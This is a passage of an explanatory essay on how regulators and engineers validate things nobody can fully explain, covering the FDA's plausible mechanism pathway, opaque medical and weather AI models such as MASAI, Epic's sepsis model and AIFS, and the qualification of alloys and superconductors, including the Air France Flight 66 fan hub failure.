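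The legal standard for approval stays the same. OTS's *FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway for Personalized Therapies* (2026) notes that approval still goes through the existing routes, and Ropes & Gray explain that a company still needs at least one adequate and well-controlled study with confirmatory evidence. However, the FDA judges that evidence differently. The first study in people can be the main one, and it may compare patients' condition after treatment with their condition before it.

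An unexplained treatment cannot meet these conditions, even if patients do well on it. Nobody could show that the kidney molecule acts on the cause of the disease or that it reached its target. For a common disease this hardly matters, because a company can run ordinary trials. But if an AI system designed a different unexplained molecule for each patient, testing could not easily make up for not knowing the mechanism. At most, doctors could alternate the molecule with a placebo in the same patient, which works only if the disease is fairly stable and the effect wears off. That rules out kidney damage, which is largely irreversible.

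A known mechanism also lets a company use evidence from one version of a treatment to support the next. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), one application could cover several targets within a gene if the same method corrects them all.

Craven (2026), in *Former officials propose changes to FDA's plausible mechanism pathway*, reports that former FDA officials Scott Gottlieb and Maarika Kimbrell want the agency to say whether different versions of a treatment share one approval or count as separate medicines. They also want it to specify how much the genetic sequence and structure may vary, and what a company must show before applying results from one version to another, such as a shared molecular mechanism or similar symptoms in the patients. The evidence might come from a single child, so a mistake in applying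 it could affect every later patient. Gottlieb and Kimbrell are also concerned about manufacturing, because it is unclear whether a treatment for one person needs the same tests as one for many.

In October 2026 the FDA answered part of this in another draft, *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products*. MichBio, a biotechnology trade association, explains in *One BLA, Multiple Variants* that a company would set limits in advance on which parts of a gene editor may vary. A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change and might not need its own clinical trial. The company would still have to check each version for unintended edits, since knowing what an editor is meant to do doesn't show where else in the genome it might cut.

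A gene therapy from Sarepta Therapeutics shows why such checks matter. In June 2025 the FDA gave the virus that delivers Sarepta's therapies a special status, which let the company reuse information about the virus in later applications. BioSpace's *Busy FDA gives rare disease sector complementary pathways, unanswered questions* reports that the agency withdrew the status within weeks, citing three deaths linked to the technology. A company can know exactly how a gene corrects a disease without knowing enough about how the delivery vehicle affects the patient.

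It is also uncertain how many patients the February framework will help. Patient groups told the Pink Sheet that many rare diseases lack good enough records of untreated patients (*US FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*). Ropes & Gray note that the FDA had recently rejected several rare-disease treatments whose evidence relied on comparisons with such records, and had asked for randomised trials instead. The FDA still listed the framework as a draft in June 2026 and does not seem to have finalised it since.

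### When the mechanism is convincing but the drug doesn't help

If the FDA accepts a convincing mechanism in place of other evidence, it can make the opposite mistake and approve a drug that does nothing for patients.

A trial that measures deaths can expose such a mistake, as CAST did for flecainide. The danger is greater when a drug with a plausible mechanism is tested on a surrogate endpoint, because the same theory may be the reason for both expecting the drug to work and trusting the surrogate, and an error in that theory would undermine both.

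This was the worry about aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. It removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain, and many researchers believe amyloid helps cause the disease. The manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 when an early analysis suggested they would fail. A later analysis with more data found that patients on the high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial but not in the other. The FDA's outside advisers did not think this showed that the drug worked.

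In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, through accelerated approval. A drug for a serious disease can qualify if it improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, but the company must normally confirm the benefit later. The surrogate here was the amount of amyloid in the brain, which aducanumab clearly reduced. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without completing the trial meant to confirm that it helped patients.

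Aducanumab may have helped some patients a little. Other antibodies that remove amyloid have since modestly slowed Alzheimer's disease in large trials, so the theory behind the drug had some basis. But in 2021 nobody could tell from a brain scan whether removing amyloid with aducanumab would preserve a patient's memory, and the two trials that might have settled the question had conflicting results. Patients who took the drug also risked swelling and bleeding in the brain.

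The prior-probability calculation has the same weakness. If regulators put a drug's prior at 50% because its mechanism is appealing, they will think that one positive trial makes it 97% likely to work. If the true prior is 5%, the drug is only 65% likely to work, and the trial won't reveal the error. With an unexplained drug, regulators at least can't overestimate the prior for this reason.

Surrogates are risky for unexplained drugs as well, for a different reason. Doctors often estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. If the kidney molecule made patients lose muscle, their creatinine would fall and their kidneys would appear to be working better. Someone who knew how the molecule worked might predict this. Without that knowledge, the company should also measure kidney function in a way that doesn't depend on muscle,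 and follow patients long enough to see whether fewer need dialysis.

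## Using a predictive model that no one can explain

Some AI systems are useful even though nobody states the patterns they use. Suppose the hospital had received not a molecule but a program that uses a kidney patient's records to estimate the chance that the kidneys will fail within two years. The program may use a real pattern, but the pattern exists only as millions of numbers inside it, and nobody can put it into a sentence that a researcher could confirm or dispute. Researchers call such a program an opaque model.

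The hospital can still test the predictions, starting with records from other hospitals, because a model can do well on familiar data for a bad reason. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, gives the example of a neural network that identifies cancer from non-medical information left in the images by mistake. If one clinic stamps a mark on the scans of its sickest patients, a model that relies on the mark will perform very well there but fail at clinics that don't use it.

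Researchers usually report a score called the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the condition than to one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients, so the hospital also has to check whether the predicted percentages are accurate. For example, about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk should lose their kidneys.

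A model can pass these tests and still not be worth using. Kidney specialists may already rank their patients as well from a blood test. Even if the model does better, patients benefit only if doctors can use the prediction to help them. The best way to find out is a trial that randomly selects which patients' doctors see the prediction. After that, the hospital should use the model only for the kinds of patient, equipment and decision in the tests. It should also keep comparing predictions with outcomes, since treatments and record-keeping change.

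### Breast screening in Sweden

Researchers in Sweden ran such a trial, called MASAI, of AI-supported breast screening. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, and a second radiologist read only those that scored 10. Lund University explains that the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

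*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% less reading. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm.

The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,934 women. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI method no worse if they could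 rule out a 20% increase. The upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, so the AI method narrowly met this criterion. The 12% lower rate with AI may be due to chance.

Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all the cancers eventually diagnosed, 80.5% compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. This is encouraging, but the figure also counts detecting a harmless cancer as a success. The trial does not show whether screening with AI will reduce deaths.

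The MASAI trial could test Transpara without anyone explaining what the program responds to in an image. Radiologists could still look at the image themselves, so the trial supports using the program together with radiologists but provides little evidence about using it alone. The trial tested version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but it was no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). A clinic that buys version 2.1 has good reason to expect results similar to MASAI's, but it has no trial of that version to rely on.

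### Sepsis alerts that hospitals adopted before testing

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, released a model that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that hospitals commonly start using such tools without testing them on their own patients.

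From 2021 on, outside researchers tested it, with poor results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that other Epic models generally scored lower in outside tests than in the company's own figures, and that their scores varied widely.

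A likely fault in the sepsis model was its use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so part of the warning came from the doctor's own suspicion. Someone reading the model could have spotted this, because it was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of risk factors, which is among the easiest kinds of model to read. But the model was proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to inspect.

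Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees and is harder to read. Hospitals can also adjust it to their own records. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

The new version still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

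### Weather forecasts, scored every day

Weather forecasters find out much sooner when a model is wrong. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long relied on a model that solves equations for the movement of air. In February 2025 it also began issuing forecasts from the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a neural network trained on past weather. In July it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes.

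Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the physics model's. AIFS predicts the position of tropical cyclones much better but tends to underestimate their strength. The Centre publishes such comparisons continually, and a committee from its member states reviews them every year. The Centre has also kept the physics model, which ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls indispensable for fine detail. AIFS works at a resolution of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics model.

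AIFS also depends on the older system for its starting point, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. When the Centre was preparing to change how it makes that estimate, it tested the first version of AIFS with the new starting data. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that errors in temperature near the ground were up to 20% larger, although AIFS itself had not changed. The Centre retrained it on the new data before the upgrade, which removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

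Daily scores did not reveal every fault in the model. In the first version, air near the top of the atmosphere moved too fast in the Hadley circulation, a vast loop of rising and sinking air in the tropics. The second version corrects this, but the correction did not directly improve the scores. Meteorologists could see the fault because they knew what the circulation should look like. They can also build some of this knowledge into the model. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that limiting the model's output to what is physically possible substantially improved its rain forecasts.

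A harder problem is weather more extreme than anything in the training data. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind more than a physics model did. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the comparison was unfair because those AI models were trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, such a model forecasts 39°C. If the temperature then reaches 42°C and breaks a record of 41°C, the model appears to have missed the record, even if its forecast was based on the correct odds.

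Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, using forecasts for land areas in 2022. Of the heat records that occurred, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI ensembles. After statistical correction, the physics ensemble performed as well as the AI ensembles on this measure, but the AI ensembles still performed better on more complete measures.

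Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reached similar conclusions about heat and cold, but found that the advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme. They also showed that some model rankings can reverse depending on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Neither group tested AIFS, and both used a single year of ensemble forecasts. This is good evidence against a general inability to forecast records, but it doesn't show that AIFS can be trusted to forecast them.

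### How soon an error shows

The models differ greatly in how long people have to wait to learn of a mistake, and some mistakes never come to light.

| Model | Error | When people find out |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Wrong temperature or rainfall | Within 15 days, the length of the forecast |
| Sepsis model | Missed case | Usually within hours or days |
| Sepsis model | False alarm | Perhaps never, if doctors treated the patient |
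| Breast screening | False alarm | After further tests |
| Breast screening | Missed cancer | Up to about two years later |
| Breast screening | Treatment of a harmless cancer | Never, for the individual woman |

Longer forecasts slow the process down even for weather. In December 2026 the Centre announced AIFS-SUBS, an experimental model that makes forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

The number of cases matters as well as the delay. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers at the rate in MASAI's comparison group. If a software change made screening 20% worse, there would be three or four more. The clinic's staff would be unlikely to notice, because the number ordinarily varies by about that much from year to year. A weather centre can check forecasts for thousands of places every day, but it also has few cases of record-breaking weather to check.

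Weather forecasters also have the advantage that their forecasts don't change the weather, whereas a medical prediction changes what doctors do and so can change whether it comes true. If a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, nobody can be sure whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

### A fault that good scores would hide

This problem affected a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to identify pneumonia patients who could safely receive treatment at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes how researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die. The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

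A less accurate program, which produced written rules, found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. This pattern appeared in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk to below average. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the care that had lowered their risk.

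The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but they didn't know how many similar patterns the networks contained. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have survived because of extra care. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, and the neural networks were never used to guide patients' treatment.

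Testing on records from other hospitals would probably not have exposed this fault, since doctors elsewhere also treat asthma patients with particular care. A model that ignored the pattern might have scored slightly worse on those records. A randomised trial could have exposed the fault, but doctors would have had to send some asthma patients home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a type of model that is both accurate and readable. It calculates a patient's risk by adding up separate contributions:

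risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each *f* is a curve that a doctor can look at, and redraw or remove if it makes no medical sense. The model had 46 of these curves and ten pairwise terms. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to read. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease that the old rules had not revealed.

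In a 2022 talk, Caruana pointed out that the uncorrected model suits a health insurer but not a doctor. The insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally receive, but a doctor who uses the same prediction to decide what care to give can endanger patients.

### Reliable, readable or explained afterwards

The philosopher Alex John London argues that for predictive models, as for drugs that work in ways no one can explain, carefully tested accuracy should count for more than an explanation. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly hold that people can be justified in trusting an opaque model's results if the methods behind it are reliable, but they add that this doesn't settle whether a doctor should act on those results. MASAI and AIFS support the view that a model can be trusted without an explanation if it is reliable.

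The asthma case is harder for London's view. A defender could reply that the pneumonia researchers tested the wrong thing, because a model that is accurate on old records may still be unsafe for deciding whom to send home. That is a good reply, but it means that a model must often be tested in a trial of its actual use, and few are. Even a trial could miss harm to a small group, such as pregnant women, if most other patients did well.

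The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws the opposite conclusion, that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Caruana's pneumonia model is strong evidence that a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so, when the data are a few dozen measurements with familiar names. This is less clear for mammograms, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

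Being able to read a model is also less useful when the pattern is new. "Asthma lowers the risk" is easy to read, but people recognised it as dangerous only because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. If the model had shown the same pattern for an unfamiliar blood protein, nobody could have told whether it was a discovery or a side effect of hospital routine. *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning* (Rowan and Doostan, 2025) raises a similar doubt about physics. It argues that having a short equation is not the same as understanding the mechanism, and questions whether a finding can be both new and interpretable when scientists lack prior knowledge.

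A third option is to keep the opaque model and add an explanation afterwards, for instance by highlighting the parts of a scan that most affected its score. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warned in 2021 that such explanations are not dependable enough to justify decisions about individual patients. A highlighted patch of lung may show which area affected the score without showing what in that area mattered. Boris Babic and colleagues argued the same year that the explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, so it may not give the real reason for the prediction.

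These explanations could make matters worse by sounding plausible. Noble (2026), an engineer who works on medical images, writes in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* that opacity already makes it easier for researchers to accept a wrong result that fits their hypothesis. Explanations are safer for finding faults than for confirming a diagnosis. If the highlighted patch is a hospital's stamp, developers can check whether the model relies on it, but a highlighted tumour doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right.

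So the case for a readable model is strongest when acting on a prediction changes the outcome and nobody can run a proper trial. It is weakest for models like AIFS, because forecasters can compare every prediction with what happens.

### What the law requires in late 2026

US law mostly favors testing, but it often accepts much less than MASAI involved. The FDA regulates many medical AI programs as devices, with stricter rules for riskier ones. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The comparison covers the device's purpose, technology and performance.

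By September 2026 the FDA had listed 1,614 authorised AI devices, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,230 were for radiology. The 510(k) route, which generally doesn't require a new clinical trial, was used for 1,553 devices, and only 21 went through premarket approval, the strictest route. None used generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The FDA has published a discussion paper on how to assess generative AI devices. Its ideas include tests of competence, confirmation in clinical use and monitoring after sale, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

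An explanation does matter in determining whether the FDA's device rules apply. Software that advises doctors can fall outside those rules if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. As with drugs, a company that can explain its product may have to submit less evidence.

Updates are particularly difficult to regulate because regulators normally assess a device at one point in time. A company can now include in its application a plan that describes future changes and how it will check them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. Rules for monitoring are less settled, and Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to check how AI devices perform once they are in use.

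The European Union's AI Act sets broader duties for "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and some systems that governments use to make decisions about individuals. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Users must also be able to interpret a system's output and use it properly, which is a much weaker requirement than having someone explain how the model produces that output.

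Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amending law that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm Cooley gives a new date of 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, a company that sells a breast-screening program in Europe has to satisfy the existing rules on medical devices, but not the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

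## Qualifying a material whose behaviour is not explained

Industry has often used materials before anyone could explain them. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, but his best catalysts were too scarce or too hard to handle for a factory. Alwin Mittasch and his colleagues at the German company BASF tested thousands of alternatives and settled on iron mixed with small amounts of other substances, such as aluminium oxide. BASF opened its first ammonia plant in 1913. Chemists worked out what happens on the iron only in the 1970s and 1980s, when Gerhard Ertl and others studied its surface and found that the slowest step is splitting nitrogen molecules into atoms. Ammonia plants still use similar catalysts.

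BASF could use a catalyst without knowing how it worked because errors showed quickly. Its chemists passed the gases over each sample and measured how much ammonia came out. If a catalyst later stopped working well in the plant, operators would see production fall and could replace it.

Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991, but chemists still only partly understand a very thin layer without which the batteries would soon fail. It forms on the negative electrode when a new cell first charges and some of the liquid inside breaks down. The layer lets lithium ions through but mostly stops the liquid from breaking down further. What it is made of and how ions cross it are hard to study because it reacts with air and changes as the battery ages. Manufacturers adjust the layer by trial, using additives and a slow first charge, and then charge and discharge sample cells hundreds of times.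 These tests are good at predicting how a phone battery will last for three years, but less good at predicting how a car battery will last for fifteen, because some faults take years to appear.

### Superconducting wire without an agreed theory

Cuprates, a family of copper oxides, carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. *Chemical Perspectives on Cuprate Superconductivity* (2026) notes that they are the only superconductors that work above the boiling point of liquid nitrogen at ordinary pressure. Liquid nitrogen is a cheap coolant, so companies make cuprate wire for power cables and strong magnets.

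Forty years after the discovery of cuprates, physicists still disagree about why they superconduct. The electrons in a superconductor form pairs, and the dispute is over what binds them. Bathinda (2026), in *40 years of cuprate high-Tc superconductors*, describes three schools of thought:

- Magnetic fluctuations in the material hold the pairs together. One objection is that the electrons themselves produce the fluctuations, which should weaken as more of the electrons pair up.
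- Electrons can pair even though they only repel one another. Theorists have a clear picture of how this works when the repulsion is weak, but in cuprates it is not.
- A magnetic interaction between neighbouring atoms, called superexchange, attracts electrons with opposite spins. In a 2022 experiment, the density of pairs varied across a crystal roughly as a calculation linked to this idea had predicted.

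Bathinda argues that none of the three explains a pattern that experimenters have found in several families of superconductor. Over part of the range of compositions, a material's resistance just before it superconducts includes a term proportional to temperature. The larger that term, the higher the temperature at which superconductivity begins.

Other physicists are more hopeful. Aichner, Barišić and Lang, in the *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (2026), call the mechanism "debated" but think that simple patterns in the data are starting to reveal it. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature Superconductivity* (October 2026) reported new evidence that a competing state of matter holds superconductivity back. But even Bi-2223, the compound in some commercial wire, is still puzzling. It has three copper-oxide layers in each repeating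 unit, and Guo, Guo and colleagues conclude in *A layer-number perspective on high-temperature superconductivity in the BSCCO family* (2026) that physicists cannot yet say what each layer contributes.

A buyer of superconducting cable doesn't need a theory of why the material superconducts. An engineer cools a length of wire, puts it in a magnetic field and raises the current until resistance appears. That current is the limit for that wire under those conditions. The missing theory matters more to people looking for a superconductor that works at room temperature, since without it they don't know which materials to try.

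### From a recipe to an approved part

Wire that loses its superconductivity can ruin a magnet, but a broken aircraft part can kill hundreds of people. Suppose an AI system proposes a new alloy for a bracket in an aircraft wing, and nobody can say why it is so strong. Engineers could still qualify it, which means collecting enough evidence for a regulator to allow a specific use. In outline, they would go through five steps:

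1. Fix the composition and the manufacturing process, including the heat treatment, in a written specification.
2. Make several batches and cut samples from different parts of each.
3. Pull the samples apart, load them repeatedly, and test them in the heat, cold and damp that the bracket will meet.
4. Calculate design values, the strengths that designers may assume.
5. Ask the regulator to approve the part for a certain range of loads, temperatures and length of service, then inspect it at intervals once it is flying.

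None of these steps requires an explanation of the alloy's strength. The FAA (2024), the US aviation regulator, lets a company establish that a material is suitable "on the basis of experience or tests", as long as the material meets an approved specification and the company considers the conditions of use. Following the specification can largely substitute for knowing the mechanism. If nobody knows which details of the recipe make the alloy strong, the manufacturer has to hold all of them steady.

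### How many samples are enough

Pieces of the same metal vary in strength, so a design value has to allow for the weak ones. The eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, a US aviation rule, sets two standards. If the failure of a single part would make the structure fail, at least 99% of pieces must be as strong as the design value. If other parts could safely take over the load, 90% is enough. In both cases, the company must have 95% confidence that the required share of pieces is strong enough. Engineers call the two design values A-basis and B-basis, respectively.

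The simplest way to get a B-basis value is to test enough samples and use the strength of the weakest. This value is too high only if every sample is stronger than the level that exactly 90% of all pieces would exceed. With *n* samples, the chance of this is 0.9^*n*, which is 5.2% for 28 samples and 4.7% for 29, so 29 are enough to bring it below 5%. For an A-basis value, the chance is 0.99^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 299 samples.

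| | B-basis | A-basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pieces at least as strong | 90% | 99% |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Used for | Parts with a backup | Parts without a backup |
| Samples needed, using the weakest | 29 | 299 |

This is the same arithmetic as for a drug's rare harms, and like a randomised trial it works without any knowledge of causes. Even an A-basis value allows one piece in 100 to be weaker than that value, which is one reason designers add a safety factor, normally 1.5 for aircraft structure.

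Companies can test fewer samples if they assume that strengths follow a bell curve. Suppose 30 samples average 500 megapascals with a standard deviation of 10. Statistical tables give a multiplier of about 3.06 for 30 samples, so the A-basis value is 500 − 3.06 × 10, or about 469. This value is reliable only if the curve is accurate for the weakest pieces, for which there are hardly any data. If one piece in 50 contains a flaw that halves its strength, there is a 55% chance that none of the 30 samples has the flaw, and the calculated value would then be far too high. With 299 samples, the chance of missing the flaw is about 0.2%.

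Both methods also assume that future pieces will resemble the ones tested. Testing three hundred samples from one plate shows a lot about that plate but little about the next. If one batch in ten comes out weak, there is a 73% chance that three batches chosen for testing are all good. The supplier might also change a furnace or a forging die without realising that it matters. Engineers who don't know why an alloy behaves as it does can't tell which changes call for new tests, so they should test again after any change.

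For especially important parts, the rule lets a company use a higher design value if it tests a specimen of each individual item before use. This replaces a statistical claim about all pieces with a measurement on each one, though it still shows only how strong the item is when new.

### Creep and the limits on extrapolation

A metal part under a steady load can slowly stretch, especially when hot. Engineers call this creep. A heat exchanger in a nuclear reactor may have to resist creep for decades, which is longer than anyone wants to test a metal before using it.

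Engineers therefore extrapolate from shorter tests, within limits. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code for pressure vessels and reactors lets them extrapolate to three times the length of a test, according to World Nuclear News' *Alloy clear for use in high-temperature reactors*. A material meant to serve for 100,000 hours, about 11 years, would then need tests of roughly 33,000 hours, or nearly four years. One meant to serve for 500,000 hours, about 57 years, would need tests of about 19 years.

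Hotter tests can shorten the wait. A common rule of thumb, the Larson–Miller parameter, treats two tests under the same load as equivalent if they have the same value of

*T* × (20 + log₁₀ *t*)

where *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *t* is the time to failure in hours. For 100,000 hours at 950°C the value is 1,223 × 25 = 30,575. At 1,000°C a sample reaches the same value after about 10,400 hours, so a 14-month test could stand in for 11 years of service.

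Predicting a metal's life from tests at a higher temperature works only if the metal fails in the same way at both temperatures. Some alloys slowly form brittle particles at their working temperature, but these particles dissolve when the metal is hotter, so the hot test would miss them and overestimate the alloy's life. Engineers who know how an alloy creeps can check for such changes under a microscope. If they don't know, extrapolating from the test data is risky even when the points lie on a neat line.

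### Why Alloy 617 took so long

Alloy 617 is a mixture of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum. According to *Creep and Creep-Fatigue of Alloy 617 Weldments*, the ASME code already allowed it in non-nuclear equipment when engineers proposed it for reactors in 1992. They withdrew the proposal after comments that too little was known about how its welds would creep, or how they would withstand creep and repeated loading together.

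Idaho National Laboratory later led a second attempt. Foro Nuclear's *A new material for high-temperature nuclear reactors* gives the cost as 15 million dollars over 12 years. Voting alone took the last three years. The proposal had to pass a working group, a subgroup and a full committee, all staffed by volunteers who meet four times a year, and was approved in late 2019. Idaho National Laboratory's *Commercial alloy qualified for new use* attributes part of the delay to lack of practice, because the code had not gained a new high-temperature material since the 1990s.

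The objections in 1992 were about missing measurements, and later measurements answered them, but the approved alloy's record still has gaps. *Results of Initial Alloy 617 High Temperature Crack Growth Testing* reports that the code permits its use at up to 950°C although little is known about how small cracks grow in it, and that earlier studies had not covered the whole approved temperature range. *Effects of Notches on the Intermediate Creep-Rupture Life of Alloy 617 Weldment* explains that the US nuclear regulator was also concerned about notches and about parts under stress from several directions at once. Approval by the code committee therefore did not mean that reactor designers could use the alloy in any shape, or that inspectors would know how long a cracked part would last.

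The next candidate, a steel called Alloy 709, is going through the same process. In 2024, researchers finished collecting the data for its first 100,000-hour approval, according to *code qualification of alloy 709 for high temperature reactor*.

### The fan hub on Air France Flight 66

Flight 66 shows that a well-tested material can fail in slightly unfamiliar conditions. On 30 September 2017 the Airbus A380 was carrying 521 people from Paris to Los Angeles. Over Greenland, the titanium hub that held the fan blades of one engine broke into at least three pieces, and the front of the engine fell off. The crew diverted to Canada and landed. *Accident to the AIRBUS A380-861 equipped with Engine Alliance GP7270 engines* (2020), the report by the French air accident investigators (BEA), warns that the result might have been catastrophic if the fragments had flown sideways instead of up and down.

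The hub was approved for 15,000 flights but failed after 3,534 because of cold dwell fatigue. Repeated loading can crack any metal. Some titanium alloys suffer extra damage when the load is held for a while, as it is when an aircraft climbs, because they creep slightly even at ordinary temperatures. The crack began below the surface, in a region where many of the metal's crystal grains pointed the same way. All forged titanium contains such regions, called macro-zones, but this one was about ten times larger and more intense than average.

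Engineers had known about cold dwell fatigue since the early 1970s, when it broke fan discs in Rolls-Royce engines. It also caused failures in General Electric engines between 1985 and 1995. The parts that failed were made of other titanium alloys. Scientists, manufacturers and regulators all considered Ti-6-4, the alloy in the A380's hub, insensitive to the problem, partly because its chemical composition put it in a different group from the alloys that had failed, and partly because it had a long service record without a known case.

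The usual tests were unlikely to correct them. Laboratories used small samples, which seldom contain a large macro-zone, and typically held the load for two minutes, much less than in a long climb. To save time, they also applied higher stresses than the hub would meet. After the accident, Pratt & Whitney, one of the engine's makers, tested samples from similar hubs and found that two-minute holds shortened their life by a factor of 6.1. That was still far too little to explain the early crack, which had begun after about 1,880 flights, about a twentieth of the 38,500 that the company's standard method predicted for the place where it started.

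A test on a component in 2007 led another manufacturer to study cold dwell fatigue in Ti-6-4, and in 2010 it changed the load limits for its own parts. It did not share this with other engine makers before the cause of the accident came to light. The BEA thinks that sharing such findings would make flying safer, but is not certain that it would have changed general practice in this case.

### Would a better theory have prevented it?

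A complete theory was not needed to find the danger, since the other manufacturer had found it by testing a component. Knowing part of the theory did not protect anyone, because the part people relied on, that Ti-6-4 belonged to a safe group of alloys, gave them a reason not to look further.

Even so, a better account of the mechanism would probably have helped, because the failure depended on a rare feature. The real figure is unknown, but if one hub in 1,000 had a macro-zone as bad as this one, engineers would have to test about 3,000 hubs at random for a 95% chance of including one. The fleet could not provide that much experience either, as only 62 hubs had made more than 3,500 flights at one stage of the inspections that followed. If engineers had understood what large macro-zones do, they could have deliberately made a few hubs with large macro-zones and held them under load for as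 long as a real climb lasts.

But manufacturers could not have used theory to identify which hubs to reject, because the only reliable way to find a macro-zone was to cut the part up. They would have had to lower the stress on every hub, or change the forging process to make large macro-zones less likely.

Finding out how the hub had failed did improve the inspections. The broken pieces lay under snow and ice in Greenland, and for 21 months the engine's makers thought a maintenance tool had probably damaged the hub's front face. Inspectors looked for surface damage there and found it on 19 other hubs. Then searchers recovered a fragment, which showed that the crack had started inside the metal, in a slot under a blade. In November 2019 the makers added an ultrasonic inspection every 330 flights to detect cracks below the surface.

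When the BEA published its report in 2020, scientists still did not fully understand how these cracks begin. EASA, the European regulator, has since proposed a way to manage the risk without that understanding. Its draft memorandum, *Cold Dwell Fatigue in Titanium Rotor Critical Parts* (June 2026), would exempt no titanium alloy from assessment. By default, engineers would examine any region of a critical part that spends at least two seconds below 200°C at more than half of the metal's average yield stress (the stress at which it starts to deform permanently). Below that threshold, they would not expect cold dwell fatigue to occur during the part's life.

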